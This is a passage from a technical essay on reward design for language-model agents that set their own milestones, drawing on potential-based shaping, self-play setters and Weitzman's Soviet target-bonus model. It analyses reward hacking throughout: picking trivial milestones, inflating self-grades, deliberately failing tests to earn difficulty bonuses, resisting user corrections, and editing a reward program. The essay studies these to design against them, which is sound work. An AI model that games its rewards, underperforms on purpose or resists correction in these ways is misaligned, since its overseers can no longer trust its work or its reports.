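Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies this to milestone bonuses. If the agent can collect a bonus only once, it can't earn more by going in circles, as the bicycle did, but the bonus can still change which course of action earns the most.

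Potentials can be based on milestones. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, which Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals achieved so far and $t$ is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag therefore raised the potential by $t/5$. The designers chose the flags, so the agent could not make them easier.

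### The end of the episode

The final term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the agent ends up, so it can affect the agent's choices. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible final states. The first gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Entering the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and entering the second is worth $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$, or about 0.1.

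An earlier remedy was to give no extra reward for the last step. Grześ points out that this only moves the problem one step back, to the potentials of the states just before the end. Setting the potential of the final state to zero does work, because the last step then takes back whatever extra reward the agent has accumulated. This applies to any state where an episode ends, including when the agent runs out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode.

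### Potentials that change

An agent that writes a new milestone changes what counts as progress, so the potential of the same situation in the world can change during an episode. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the payments still cancel if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times of arrival. When the agent leaves $s$, the program must deduct the number it paid earlier, even if it would now rate $s$ differently.

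They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Every time the agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to increase with distance from the goal. The agents took longer to learn than one without shaping, but they still learned the 41-step route.

Later papers differ on whether this result applies when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on it to keep improving a potential throughout training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential for language models, because the standard guarantee does not directly apply to one that changes along with the policy. Within an episode, the payments cancel whether the potential is fixed or changing, as long as the program stores them.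 Between episodes, however, the agent's value estimates may still be based on an older potential and take time to correct.

### Charging for a change of milestone

To apply the method to self-set milestones, let the potential $\Phi(s, g)$ measure progress towards the milestone $g$ in state $s$, multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. Writing a milestone is one of the agent's actions. The extra reward for a step is

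$$F = \gamma\Phi(s', g') - \Phi(s, g),$$

where $g$ is the milestone in force before the step and $g'$ the one in force after it. If the agent replaces a milestone it has reached with one it has not started, the potential falls and the agent pays for the difference.

The total is exactly zero if the potential is also zero at the end of the episode and the agent starts with no milestone and a potential of zero. If the agent started with a milestone instead, the starting term $-\Phi(s_0, g_0)$ would depend on that first milestone $g_0$, and the agent would gain by choosing one that the grader scores as barely begun.

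The table shows a coding agent setting and reaching three trivial milestones, assuming no discounting and a weight of 1. A milestone's potential is 1 if the agent has reached it and 0 otherwise.

| Event | Pay only for progress within a milestone | Also charge for switching | Also set the final potential to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "open the file" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens it | +1 | +1 | +1 |
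| Writes "read the first function" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Reads it | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Writes "list the existing tests" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lists them | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Episode ends | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent loses no reward by switching milestones, it earns a reward of 1 for every trivial milestone. It could alternate between "open the file" and "close the file", like the bicycle riding in circles. In the bug-fix example, the threshold for ten easy milestones is again about 0.021.

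If the reward includes the change in potential from switching milestones but the final potential is not subtracted, the agent gains by ending the episode on a milestone it has reached. With only one milestone per attempt, the agent again does better with the easy one when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. If the agent may switch, it can do better still by working under the demanding milestone and writing "open the file" just before it finishes, for a return of $0.5 + \lambda$. This does not make the repair worse, but the last milestone in the log does not describe the work the agent did.

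When all the charges are applied, the easy milestone is worth 0.3 and the demanding one 0.5 at every $\lambda$, the same as when the designer credits the milestone text with only the task reward.

The cancellation also removes the incentive to inflate grades, provided that the agent cannot alter the stored grades, because any reward an inflated grade adds is subtracted later in the episode. The agent also has no incentive to resist a user who replaces its milestone. In the earlier example, the agent resisted a helpful correction whenever $\lambda$ was above 0.4, but with cancelling rewards it prefers the correction at every $\lambda$.

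### A framework for subgoals from language models

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply shaping to an agent that follows subgoals written by a language model. The language model also scores how close the agent is to its current subgoal, from 0 to 1, and a constant times this score serves as the potential. They treat the state and the subgoal together as one enlarged state, and they pay

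$$F(s, g, s') = \gamma\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g).$$

They prove that, for any bounded potential, every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal for the original task, provided the rule for choosing subgoals depends only on the state and the current subgoal. In the proof, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0, g_0)$ plus a term that goes to zero over an infinite horizon.

However, the formula has the same subgoal $g$ in both terms, so it never charges for a switch. Whenever the subgoal changes from $g_t$ to $g_{t+1}$, the sum keeps the extra term

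$$\gamma^{t+1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}, g_t) - \Phi(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1})\right].$$

The proof therefore works only if these terms are zero, for example because the subgoal never changes.

The proposition can fail otherwise, even when the agent does not choose its subgoals. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent can finish its task at once for a reward of 1. It can also take a one-step detour that completes its current subgoal, then finish for a discounted reward of 0.9. The detour raises the potential from 0 to 1. A fixed program then issues a new subgoal, for which the potential is 0, and the potential is also 0 once the task is done. The detour therefore earns an extra 0.9, for a total of 1.8, so the agent prefers it even though the task reward alone favours finishing at once. If the formula scored the new state with the new subgoal, the detour would return only 0.9.

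Hounwanou and colleagues' framework does not cover an agent that picks its subgoals freely. In their model, the agent's actions affect only the world, and the environment schedules the subgoals. An agent could follow a rule that satisfies their condition, choosing each subgoal based on the state and the current subgoal. But their proposition compares ways of acting under a given rule, whereas an agent that sets its own milestones also compares rules. Different rules can begin with different subgoals, so the starting term $-\Phi(s_0, g_0)$ is no longer constant across the options being compared. To cover self-set milestones, the framework needs the charge for switching, a start without a milestone, and a set of actions that includes writing a milestone.

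The experiments do not test these points. Hounwanou and colleagues checked the proposition on a problem with three states, two actions and no subgoals. The best policy stayed the same under four different potentials, one of them with values 10 to 20 times the task reward. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the optimal value should fall from 0.9 to −0.1, but they report 0.71. The 0.81 difference is the discounted potential of the final state, which they did not set to zero. This did not change the best policy because the problem has only one final state.

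They also ran a pilot on a gridworld in which the agent must find a key and open a door, with the shaping reward turned off to save computing time. The agent with subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and an ordinary learner in 28.1%, but the difference is uncertain because each figure comes from three short training runs. The agent never completed a subgoal. The program that checked for completion looked for phrases such as "unlock the door", while the language model wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again".

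### The same optimum but different learning

The guarantee covers which policies are best, but shaping can still affect how quickly an agent finds them. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for a fixed potential, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential therefore acts like a first guess about which states are valuable. If it makes opening files seem very valuable, the agent may spend much of its training opening files before it learns otherwise.

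A designer can use milestone rewards that cancel out over an episode to guide the choice of subgoals early in training. *S3* (2026) describes a two-level agent whose upper level picks subgoals for the lower one. A potential-based reward discourages the upper level from picking subgoals that make the agent's rough model of the environment less certain.

If the setter and the worker are separate learners, the guarantee is weaker. Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping preserves the set of equilibria but can change which one the learners reach. In an equilibrium, neither learner can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. In a coordination game, two agents without shaping settled on the best joint policy in fewer than 10% of cases, and agents shaped with random potentials did so more often. A setter and a worker could likewise get stuck on easy milestones, because the worker never practises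 demanding ones and so the setter never sees their benefit.

### Why practical systems give up exact cancellation

If milestone rewards cancel exactly and there is no discounting, they add the same constant to the total reward of every attempt from the same starting state. When GRPO compares the total rewards of whole attempts, that constant cancels, so the milestone rewards don't affect what the agent learns.

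*TACO* (2026) trains agents to use tools and applies a potential-based reward to whole attempts under GRPO. It describes the theorem only as an argument that the reward is sound, not as a guarantee for the complete method. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that adding progress to the score of a whole attempt does not improve performance, but crediting progress to the turn in which it occurs does.

Milestone payments can still cancel when each step gets its own credit. If a step's credit includes every payment from that step onward, those payments add up to $-\Phi(s_t, g_t)$, a number fixed before the agent acts at that step. *PhysEDA* (2026) explains that the potential can then make the training signal less noisy, but does not change which actions it reinforces on average.

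*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of the milestone reward by discounting later rewards more heavily. It calculates each reward with discount factor $\gamma$ but adds up the rewards with the smaller factor $\gamma\rho$. The intermediate potentials cancel at $\rho = 1$, but below 1 the agent gains more reward for early progress than it later loses. The paper also leaves the final potential in place and states that the result is not the classical policy-invariant method.

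Their agents outperformed ordinary GRPO by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points in all six comparisons on household tasks and simple science experiments. Part of the gain may come from giving each step its own credit, since the GRPO agents received one score per attempt. A language model wrote the milestones in advance from a successful expert attempt, so the agents could not choose easy ones.

For self-set milestones, the same discounting brings the incentive back. Suppose the coding agent opens the file one step after choosing its milestone, or finishes a working test after six, and the episode ends after eleven. With $\gamma = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and all the charges in place, the returns are

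$$\text{easy: } 0.094 + 0.586\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{demanding: } 0.157 + 0.131\lambda.$$

The agent does better with the easy milestone when $\lambda$ is above about 0.14, because the reward comes sooner and the deduction at the end counts for much less than the reward.

Other designers accept inexact shaping for similar reasons. For very long tasks, on which often no attempt finishes, *Tev* (2026) scores the agent's workspace after every turn against known correct intermediate states, so attempts differ in reward even if they all fail. Wang and colleagues give another reason for the inexact reward in MiRA: suitable exact potentials are rarely available for tasks as complex as web browsing.

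Inexact shaping can do harm even when the extra rewards add up to little. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded language agents for improvements in how well they predicted their next observation. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, while the reward for completing the task was 10. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld fell to about 1%, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward. The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly.

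The cause was that GRPO also divides each score by the standard deviation of its group. Wang's program scored individual steps, so a reward and its later deduction fell on different steps. When every attempt in a group failed, the small prediction rewards supplied most of the variation, and the division scaled them up to the size of scores in other groups. Reducing their weight from 0.1 to 0.01 made almost no difference, because the standard deviation shrank too. When Wang removed the division but kept the extra reward, the success rate was 51.6%, about the same as the 52.6% reached with neither.

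Wang's agents made the predictions that determined their potential, much as an agent with self-set milestones writes the goals that determine its potential. If such an agent fails every attempt, and its training scores single steps in this way, opening a file could earn nearly as much credit at $\lambda = 0.01$ as at $\lambda = 0.1$.

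## Rewarding the agent for choosing demanding milestones

If milestone rewards cancel out over an episode, the agent gains nothing from choosing either easy or demanding milestones. A designer can instead keep rewarding milestones that the agent reaches and add a bonus for choosing demanding ones. The agent still has an incentive to choose easy milestones such as "open the file", but a large enough bonus can outweigh it. The bonus requires a measure of how demanding a milestone is, and the agent may learn to exploit that measure.

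### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Such rewards come from research on autotelic agents, which generate their own goals and practise them to build skills, often without any outside task. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes several designs. In some, one policy proposes goals for another and earns reward for goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. In GoalGAN, the agent records how often it reaches each goal, and a generator learns to produce goals that the agent reaches only some of the time.

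A simple reward of this kind is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of reaching the goal. It is 0 for a goal that the agent always or never reaches, and 1 for a goal that it reaches half the time. In the bug-fix example, "open the file" has $p = 1$ and receives 0, while "write a test that reproduces the bug" has $p = 0.6$ and receives 0.96. If the designer adds this payment with weight $\mu$ to the usual rewards, the expected returns are

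$$\text{easy: } 0.3 + \lambda \qquad\qquad \text{demanding: } 0.5 + 0.6\lambda + 0.96\mu.$$

At $\lambda = 0.6$ the agent previously preferred the easy milestone by 0.90 to 0.86, so any $\mu$ above about 0.04 reverses the choice. If the agent could write the test only 20% of the time, with the same chance of repair, $\mu$ would have to exceed 0.44.

The designer also has to estimate $p$. A single attempt gives an estimate of 0 or 1, so the reward is always 0. With $k$ attempts at the same milestone, the average reward is $1 - 1/k$ times what it would be if $p$ were known exactly, so eight attempts would give the test an average reward of 0.84 instead of 0.96.

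The formula has no term for whether the milestone is useful. Suppose the agent writes the milestone "a simulated coin lands heads". Its chance of success is one half, so the agent receives the maximum bonus of 1. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the test is still the better choice unless $\mu$ exceeds 6.5. But the coin becomes more attractive as the agent gets better at writing the test. Once the agent can write it 90% of the time, the test's bonus falls to 0.36, and the coin is the better choice when $\mu$ is above 0.69.

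### Learning progress

Colas and colleagues point out that goals with random outcomes can look intermediate in difficulty even though the agent cannot learn from them. One remedy is to favour learning progress, the change in the agent's success rate over recent practice. If practice has raised the agent's success at writing tests from 20% to 60%, its learning progress is 0.4. For opening files it is 0, and for the coin it is 0 apart from chance fluctuations.

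Many of these agents use the absolute value of the change, so they also return to skills that are getting worse. This is sensible when the estimate only decides what to practise. If it were a reward, an agent that planned far enough ahead could let its success rate fall from 60% to 10% and then raise it back to 60%, earning 0.5 each way.

Learning progress is also a poor guide to which milestones help with a particular task. Once the agent's success at writing tests has levelled off at 60%, it gets no reward for the test milestone, even though that milestone still raises the chance of a repair from 0.3 to 0.5.

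### A prover that writes its own exercises

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, applied a difficulty rule to theorem proving. One language model plays both roles, a conjecturer that writes new statements and a prover that tries to prove them. The conjecturer starts from a statement that the prover has already proved and a lemma used in that proof. The prover then makes 32 attempts at the new conjecture, and a proof checker such as Lean decides which succeed. The conjecturer trains only on conjectures that meet these conditions:

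- The prover succeeds in at least one attempt but in no more than a quarter of them.
- The proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer started from.
- The conjecture passes a filter for elegance, which guards against artificially complicated statements.

Neither milestone in the bug-fix example would qualify, because even the test succeeds too often. So the rule keeps pushing the conjecturer towards harder statements as the prover improves.

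In one example, the seed statement is $1 + x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the conjecturer generalizes it to $1 + x^n \le (1+x)^{2n}$. Such conjectures give the prover far more successful proofs to learn from than the original problems do. At one point in training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements succeeded, while the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures.

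STP eventually proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of translated mathematics problems. The previous best method, which only retrains a prover on its own successful proofs, proved 13.2%. When Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand, they judged 13 unprovable, for example because the original problem left out an assumption. They estimate that even a perfect prover could prove only 39% to 69% of LeanWorkbook.

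The conjectures are exercises that only have to teach the prover something, unlike Bourbaki's lemmas, which are meant as steps in a particular proof. A milestone should also help with the task at hand, and a difficulty rule does not measure whether it does.

### Difficult problems that teach nothing

The weakness appeared when Bailey, Wen and colleagues trained a similar system for longer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). They aimed to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 problems in Lean. For each unsolved problem, a conjecturer wrote a simpler related one. If the solver succeeded on a share $s$ of its attempts at the new problem, the conjecturer received a reward of $1 - s$, but it received 0 for impossible problems and for the easiest 30% of each batch.

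With this reward alone, the conjecturer increasingly produced long statements that joined many clauses with "or". These came to make up over 80% of its output, compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as in the original set. The solver had more solvable exercises than before, but it solved fewer of the original problems.

Bailey and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by a score from a "Guide", a frozen copy of the starting model that judged whether each exercise was relevant and clearly stated. They estimate that with unlimited training the solver would reach 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point gap is modest, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Showing the conjecturer the unsolved problems mattered more. Without either the Guide or the unsolved problems, the conjecturer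 still wrote plenty of hard problems, but the solver did no better than one trained without exercises.

A frozen conjecturer could not drift, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it wrote. Training with the frozen conjecturer worked better than training without exercises, but worse than training with either of the trained conjecturers that saw the unsolved problems.

A learned Guide might be open to the same exploits as any other language-model grader. Here, people read the generated problems during a long trial run and improved the Guide's instructions by telling it which flaws to mark down.

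A difficulty reward can also fail because the solver changes. Bailey and colleagues found that one common training method made the solver's attempts at a problem nearly identical, so it solved the problem either always or never, and the conjecturer could then get almost no reward. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's outputs lose variety faster when it is trained in both roles than when it is trained only as the solver.

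### Randomness as a source of difficulty

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses how an ideal setter would respond to a reward for difficulty. In the paper's system, a language model plants bugs in software and then tries to repair them. The reward for planting a bug rises as fewer repairs succeed, but turns negative if none do. With eight attempts per bug, the expected reward is highest when about 20% of repairs succeed.

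A setter that controls the tests can reach that rate without posing any problem, by writing a test that passes at random 20% of the time. Requiring tests to give the same result every time does not prevent this, because the test can compute its result from the text of the submitted code. The result is then fixed for each submission but varies unpredictably between submissions.

Even with valid tests, a setter can stick to one kind of problem and adjust a single property. For example, it could set longer and longer multiplications and always find a length at which the solver succeeds 20% of the time. The proposed safeguards are to base problems on a wide range of real code and to stop training before the setter finds these strategies.

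In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) observed a related failure. One model wrote short Python programs and then predicted what they would print, and the reward for writing a program was 1 minus the share of correct predictions. In some runs, a filter ran each program twice and rejected it if it crashed or its two outputs differed. The model's accuracy on separate test problems started at about 14%. It rose to between 67% and 71% with the filter and fell below 1% without it, under each of the several reward rules the researchers used.

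In the runs where the solver's reward came from real program outputs, the unfiltered programs often depended on accidents such as the order in which Python stored items. These runs no longer collapsed when the researchers switched to a tiny language in which every program has one definite output.

A designer could filter milestones in a similar way, by checking the same piece of work twice and rejecting any milestone whose verdict changes. That would exclude the coin, but not a test that computes its result from the code or a milestone that is hard, well defined and irrelevant.

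Penalizing invalid proposals, rather than just filtering them out, can make valid ones rarer. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a proposer wrote questions for a search agent and received a reward of 0 for each invalid one. When the researchers instead deducted 0.1 for each question that failed their filter, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. Meanwhile, the search agent's reward rose because it was practising on a small store of old questions.

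### Paying for what the solver learns

A setter can be rewarded when its exercises improve the solver at something the designer cares about. The direct way to measure this is to train a copy of the solver on some of the exercises and test how much it improves on reference problems. This resembles rewarding a planner through its executor, except that the solver, which plays the executor's role, learns from the setter's text as well as using it.

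*CompassPlay* (2026) describes an estimate that takes less computation. Learning from an exercise pushes the solver's weights in some direction, and so does learning from the reference problems. The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between these two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two equally hard exercises can therefore earn very different rewards.

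The researchers trained a model on coding exercises that it wrote itself, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference.

| Reward for writing exercises | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Match with reference problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The difficulty reward helped with coding but not with mathematics. The first row comes from a single training run and the others from three each, so small differences may be due to chance.

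The setter also exploited this reward in a second experiment, on theorem proving, where it could see the theorem whose proof served as the reference. Up to 96% of its eligible conjectures became near-copies of that theorem, many with only the names changed. The researchers reduced the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much a conjecture's wording differed from the theorem's.

The obvious reference for a milestone is the task itself, and a setter can copy that too. If the task is to repair a bug, the milestone "Repair the bug" is relevant, demanding and checkable, but it gives the agent no guidance on how to begin.

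### When failure makes a milestone look harder

A difficulty reward depends on how often the solver fails, and an agent that sets its own milestones is also the solver. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) presents sharing weights between the two roles as an advantage, because what the model learns in one helps it in the other. Sharing weights could also lead the agent to fail on purpose to increase this reward.

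Whether the agent would gain from that depends on the sum of the two rewards. In Pu and colleagues' setup, when real outputs determine both rewards, the solver earns $s$ on average and the setter earns $1 - s$. The sum averages 1 whatever the agent does, so an agent that maximized it would have no reason to solve anything. In the bug-planting system, the solver earns $2s - 1$ on average and the setter earns $1 - (1 + c)s$ for some constant $c$, as long as some repairs succeed and some fail. The sum is $(1 - c)s$, so if $c$ is below 1 and the two rewards count equally, the agent still gets more reward by succeeding.

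With the reward term $4p(1-p)$, the agent can earn more by failing on purpose. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are equal and the agent can write a working test 90% of the time. If it works honestly, it earns $0.9\lambda + 0.36\lambda = 1.26\lambda$. If it spoils some of its tests just before the check, so that only 62.5% pass, it earns $0.625\lambda + 0.938\lambda$, or about $1.56\lambda$. This need not make the repair worse, because the agent can use each working test before spoiling it.

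Ordinary training gives the agent little reason to spoil a test if each role is credited only with its own reward, since the solver then gets no reward for a spoiled test. The danger arises when the agent plans across both roles, or when a designer adds the rewards together and credits everything the agent writes with the total. A designer can avoid it by measuring $p$ with a frozen copy of the agent, whose failures the agent does not control.

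Grading errors distort estimates of difficulty in the same way. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) warns that a solver that exploits a faulty checker also corrupts any choice of problems based on the solver's success rate. An agent that grades itself could collect the full reward for difficulty by marking half of its tests as failed, without deliberately failing any.

### A bonus for ambitious targets

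Economists studied self-set targets long before language models existed. Soviet factory managers had reason to understate what their factories could produce, because a low target made the bonus easier to earn. A reform that began in 1971 let managers choose their own targets and tied the bonus to the target they chose. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the economist Martin Weitzman analysed how managers should choose.

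The planners propose a tentative target $\bar y$ with a basic bonus $\bar B$. The manager replaces it with a target $\hat y$, the factory produces $y$, and the manager's bonus is

$$B = \bar B + \beta(\hat y - \bar y) + \begin{cases} \alpha(y - \hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y \\ -\gamma(\hat y - y) & \text{if } y < \hat y \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } 0 < \alpha < \beta < \gamma.$$

Each unit of target adds $\beta$. Each unit produced above the target adds only $\alpha$, and each unit of shortfall subtracts $\gamma$. A manager who knows exactly what the factory will produce does best by announcing that amount as the target.

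If output is uncertain, consider raising the target by one small unit. The manager gains $\beta$ for the higher target. If the factory produces enough, that unit no longer earns $\alpha$ as extra output, so the net gain is $\beta - \alpha$. If it does not, the shortfall grows by one unit and the net loss is $\gamma - \beta$. Let $m$ be the probability of missing the target. At the best target the expected gain and loss are equal:

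$$(1 - m)(\beta - \alpha) = m(\gamma - \beta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{\beta - \alpha}{\gamma - \alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 4$, the manager should choose a target that the factory will miss one third of the time. Planners can make targets more ambitious by lowering $\alpha$ or $\gamma$, or raising $\beta$.

This rule suits a reward function for milestones that can be counted. Suppose a program fails many tests, and the coding agent expects to fix between one and ten of them, with every number equally likely. With the same coefficients and without the constant terms, a target of 1 gives an expected bonus of 6.5, a target of 4 gives 7.7 and a target of 10 gives 2. The best target is 4, which the agent misses 30% of the time, the closest a whole-number target can get to one third.

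The bonus can still favour an easy milestone. Suppose opening the file counts as one unit of progress and writing a working test counts as two. Weitzman's basic model assumes that the target does not affect output, so the agent writes a working test 60% of the time whatever it announces. It would miss the test target 40% of the time, which is above the acceptable failure rate of one third, so it announces only that it will open the file. If the designer lowers $\gamma$ to 3, the acceptable rate rises to one half and the agent announces the test.

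Weitzman also considers managers who can make up a shortfall with extra effort. If the effort for one more unit costs them less than $\gamma$, they work until they reach the target. That cost then replaces $\gamma$ in the formula, which makes the best target more ambitious.

The scheme depends on someone other than the agent deciding what counts as a unit. An agent that could define its own units would split "open the file" into ten steps and announce all ten. The scheme also rewards accurate forecasts of output, even if the output is useless. Weitzman recommends setting $\beta$ in proportion to the value of a promised unit, $\alpha$ to the value of an unexpected one and $\gamma$ to the harm of an unexpected shortfall, but for many milestones the designer does not know these values.

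### The ratchet effect

Planners tend to raise a factory's next target after a good year. Managers who expect this hold back output to keep future targets low, a problem known as the ratchet effect. Weitzman notes that the reform reduces the problem without removing it, and he leaves it out of his formal analysis. Snowberger (1977) began to analyse the effect with a two-period model in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's paper.

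The ratchet restores the motive to aim low. If each unit produced this year raises next year's tentative target $\bar y$ by a fraction $r$ of a unit, and everything else stays the same, then each unit also lowers next year's bonus by $r\beta$, because the bonus contains the term $-\beta\bar y$.

With coefficients of 1, 2 and 4 again and $r = 0.75$, a unit above the target earns the manager 1 now and costs 1.5 later, so the manager stops production at the target. By raising the target one unit, the manager then gains 0.5 (2 now minus 1.5 later) if the factory can produce the unit and loses 2 if it cannot. The best target is now one that the factory misses 20% of the time instead of 33%. At $r = 1$, a higher target brings no gain even when the factory meets it, so the manager chooses a target that the factory is certain to meet.

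An AI agent has this motive to hold back only if it plans beyond its current attempt, for example because it keeps a memory across tasks and expects its user to demand more after each success. The Soviet reform weakened the ratchet by fixing the tentative targets and coefficients for five years at a time. A designer could also base an AI agent's starting target on other agents' results at the same task, which the agent cannot lower by holding back.

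## Whether trained language models follow these incentives

A language model in training is usually not shown its reward formula, whereas a Soviet factory manager could read the bonus formula and work out the best target. Training makes the behaviour that earned reward more likely, but it need not make reward one of the model's goals.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) used this point to object to much of the theory of reward tampering. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and expects that training will not usually produce one. Suppose a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and grabbing it. The AI may later learn that the button causes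 these changes, but training has never strengthened a plan to get the button pressed, so the AI has no particular motive to press it.

Turner argues that training selects for high reward, but just as strongly for everything that goes with it. If an agent receives reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. Some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions such as trying every action, which would soon destroy an agent in the real world. Langlois and Everitt's results for Q-learning also assume that the agent tries every action.

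Turner later limited the claim to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, a family that includes GRPO. The essay also does not settle what happens when the agent starts as a language model. The starting point matters because, in the most direct route Turner describes to a reward optimizer, the agent already makes some decisions for the sake of reward, and training reinforces this. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can consider reward in their decisions from the start.

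### What the theory still predicts

The theory describes what training selects for even if a model does not pursue reward, because policy-gradient methods adjust the model to raise its expected reward. In the bug-fix example, training pushes the agent towards "open the file" whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.5. This can happen without the agent reasoning about reward, because it will sometimes write something as ordinary as "open the file" anyway. Turner also considers selection arguments useful for suggesting possible failures, provided someone then checks whether training could produce them.

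The objection is strongest when the agent rarely writes the easy milestone. The push is proportional to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the probability that the agent writes it. If the agent writes it once in a thousand attempts, the push is about 250 times weaker than if it writes it half the time. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would contain the easy milestone. If $x$ is zero, training has nothing to reinforce, no matter how large $\lambda$ is.

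For common milestones, then, both views predict much the same behaviour during training. Their predictions differ once the reward rule changes. Suppose training at $\lambda = 0.6$ has taught the agent to write "open the file", and the designer then tells it that milestones no longer earn anything. A reward-seeking agent returns to the demanding milestone at once, because this raises the chance of a repair from 0.3 to 0.5, while an agent acting from habit keeps writing "open the file" until further training changes it. Habit also does not easily explain why an agent would edit its reward program the first time it gets the chance.

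### A model that writes its own grading criteria

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained a model under almost exactly the incentive in question. Given an instruction, the model, Qwen3-8B-Base, first writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and then writes the answer. A second model, trained beforehand, decides which criteria the answer meets. The first model is therefore the setter but not the grader. Its reward is

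$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{ref}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{self}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the share of criteria in a reference rubric that the answer meets. The reference rubric comes from an existing dataset and is hidden from the model. $R_{\text{self}}$ is the same share for the model's own rubric. In both, explicit requirements count twice as much as general principles of quality.

Yu and colleagues warn that $R_{\text{self}}$ gives the model an incentive to write a few trivial criteria. The last term, meant to prevent this, is highest for a rubric with 10 criteria and falls to zero at 5 or 15. This rules out very short lists, but ten trivial criteria would still earn full marks. The same total reward also credits both the rubric and the answer, so training can reinforce easy criteria directly.

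In a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, replacing one that the model meets 60% of the time with one that it always meets raises $R_{\text{self}}$ by 0.04 on average, which adds 0.02 to the total reward. This is a net gain unless the replacement also makes the answer worse by enough to lower its score on the reference rubric, $R_{\text{ref}}$, by more than about 0.07. Without the reference rubric, nothing in the reward would discourage the replacement.

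The researchers first trained the model to imitate rubrics and answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared three versions of the reward. The table shows the model's average score on three instruction-following tests, the share of its own criteria it met on two of those tests, and the accuracy of a separate judge that used the model's rubrics to compare answers.

| Training | Instruction following | Own criteria met (IFEval / IFBench) | Judge's accuracy with the rubrics |
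|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.22 | 58.91 / 60.15 | 71.74 |
| Then reference rubric only | 56.81 | 68.70 / 75.12 | 74.55 |
| Then own rubric only | 57.17 | 69.00 / 75.45 | 68.13 |
| Then both | 57.88 | 69.38 / 77.82 | 73.63 |

The model followed instructions about as well after training on its own rubric alone as on the reference rubric alone. Easy criteria in its own rubric cannot inflate these scores, because the tests have their own standards. A 4-billion-parameter model did better with its own rubric, averaging 43.21 on two of the tests, compared with 39.55 with the reference rubric and 41.48 with both.

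Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the criteria became easier, but their figures show little sign of it. A model that had learned to write trivial criteria would meet nearly all of them, whereas this one still failed between 22% and 31%. The share it met also rose almost as much when only the reference rubric counted and easy criteria earned no reward.

When only the model's own rubric counted, its rubrics got worse for judging other answers. Easier criteria could cause this, but so could criteria that suit the model's own way of writing, which is closer to Yu and colleagues' explanation. Grading a fixed set of old answers against both the old and new rubrics would help show which explanation is right, because more answers would pass if the new criteria were easier.

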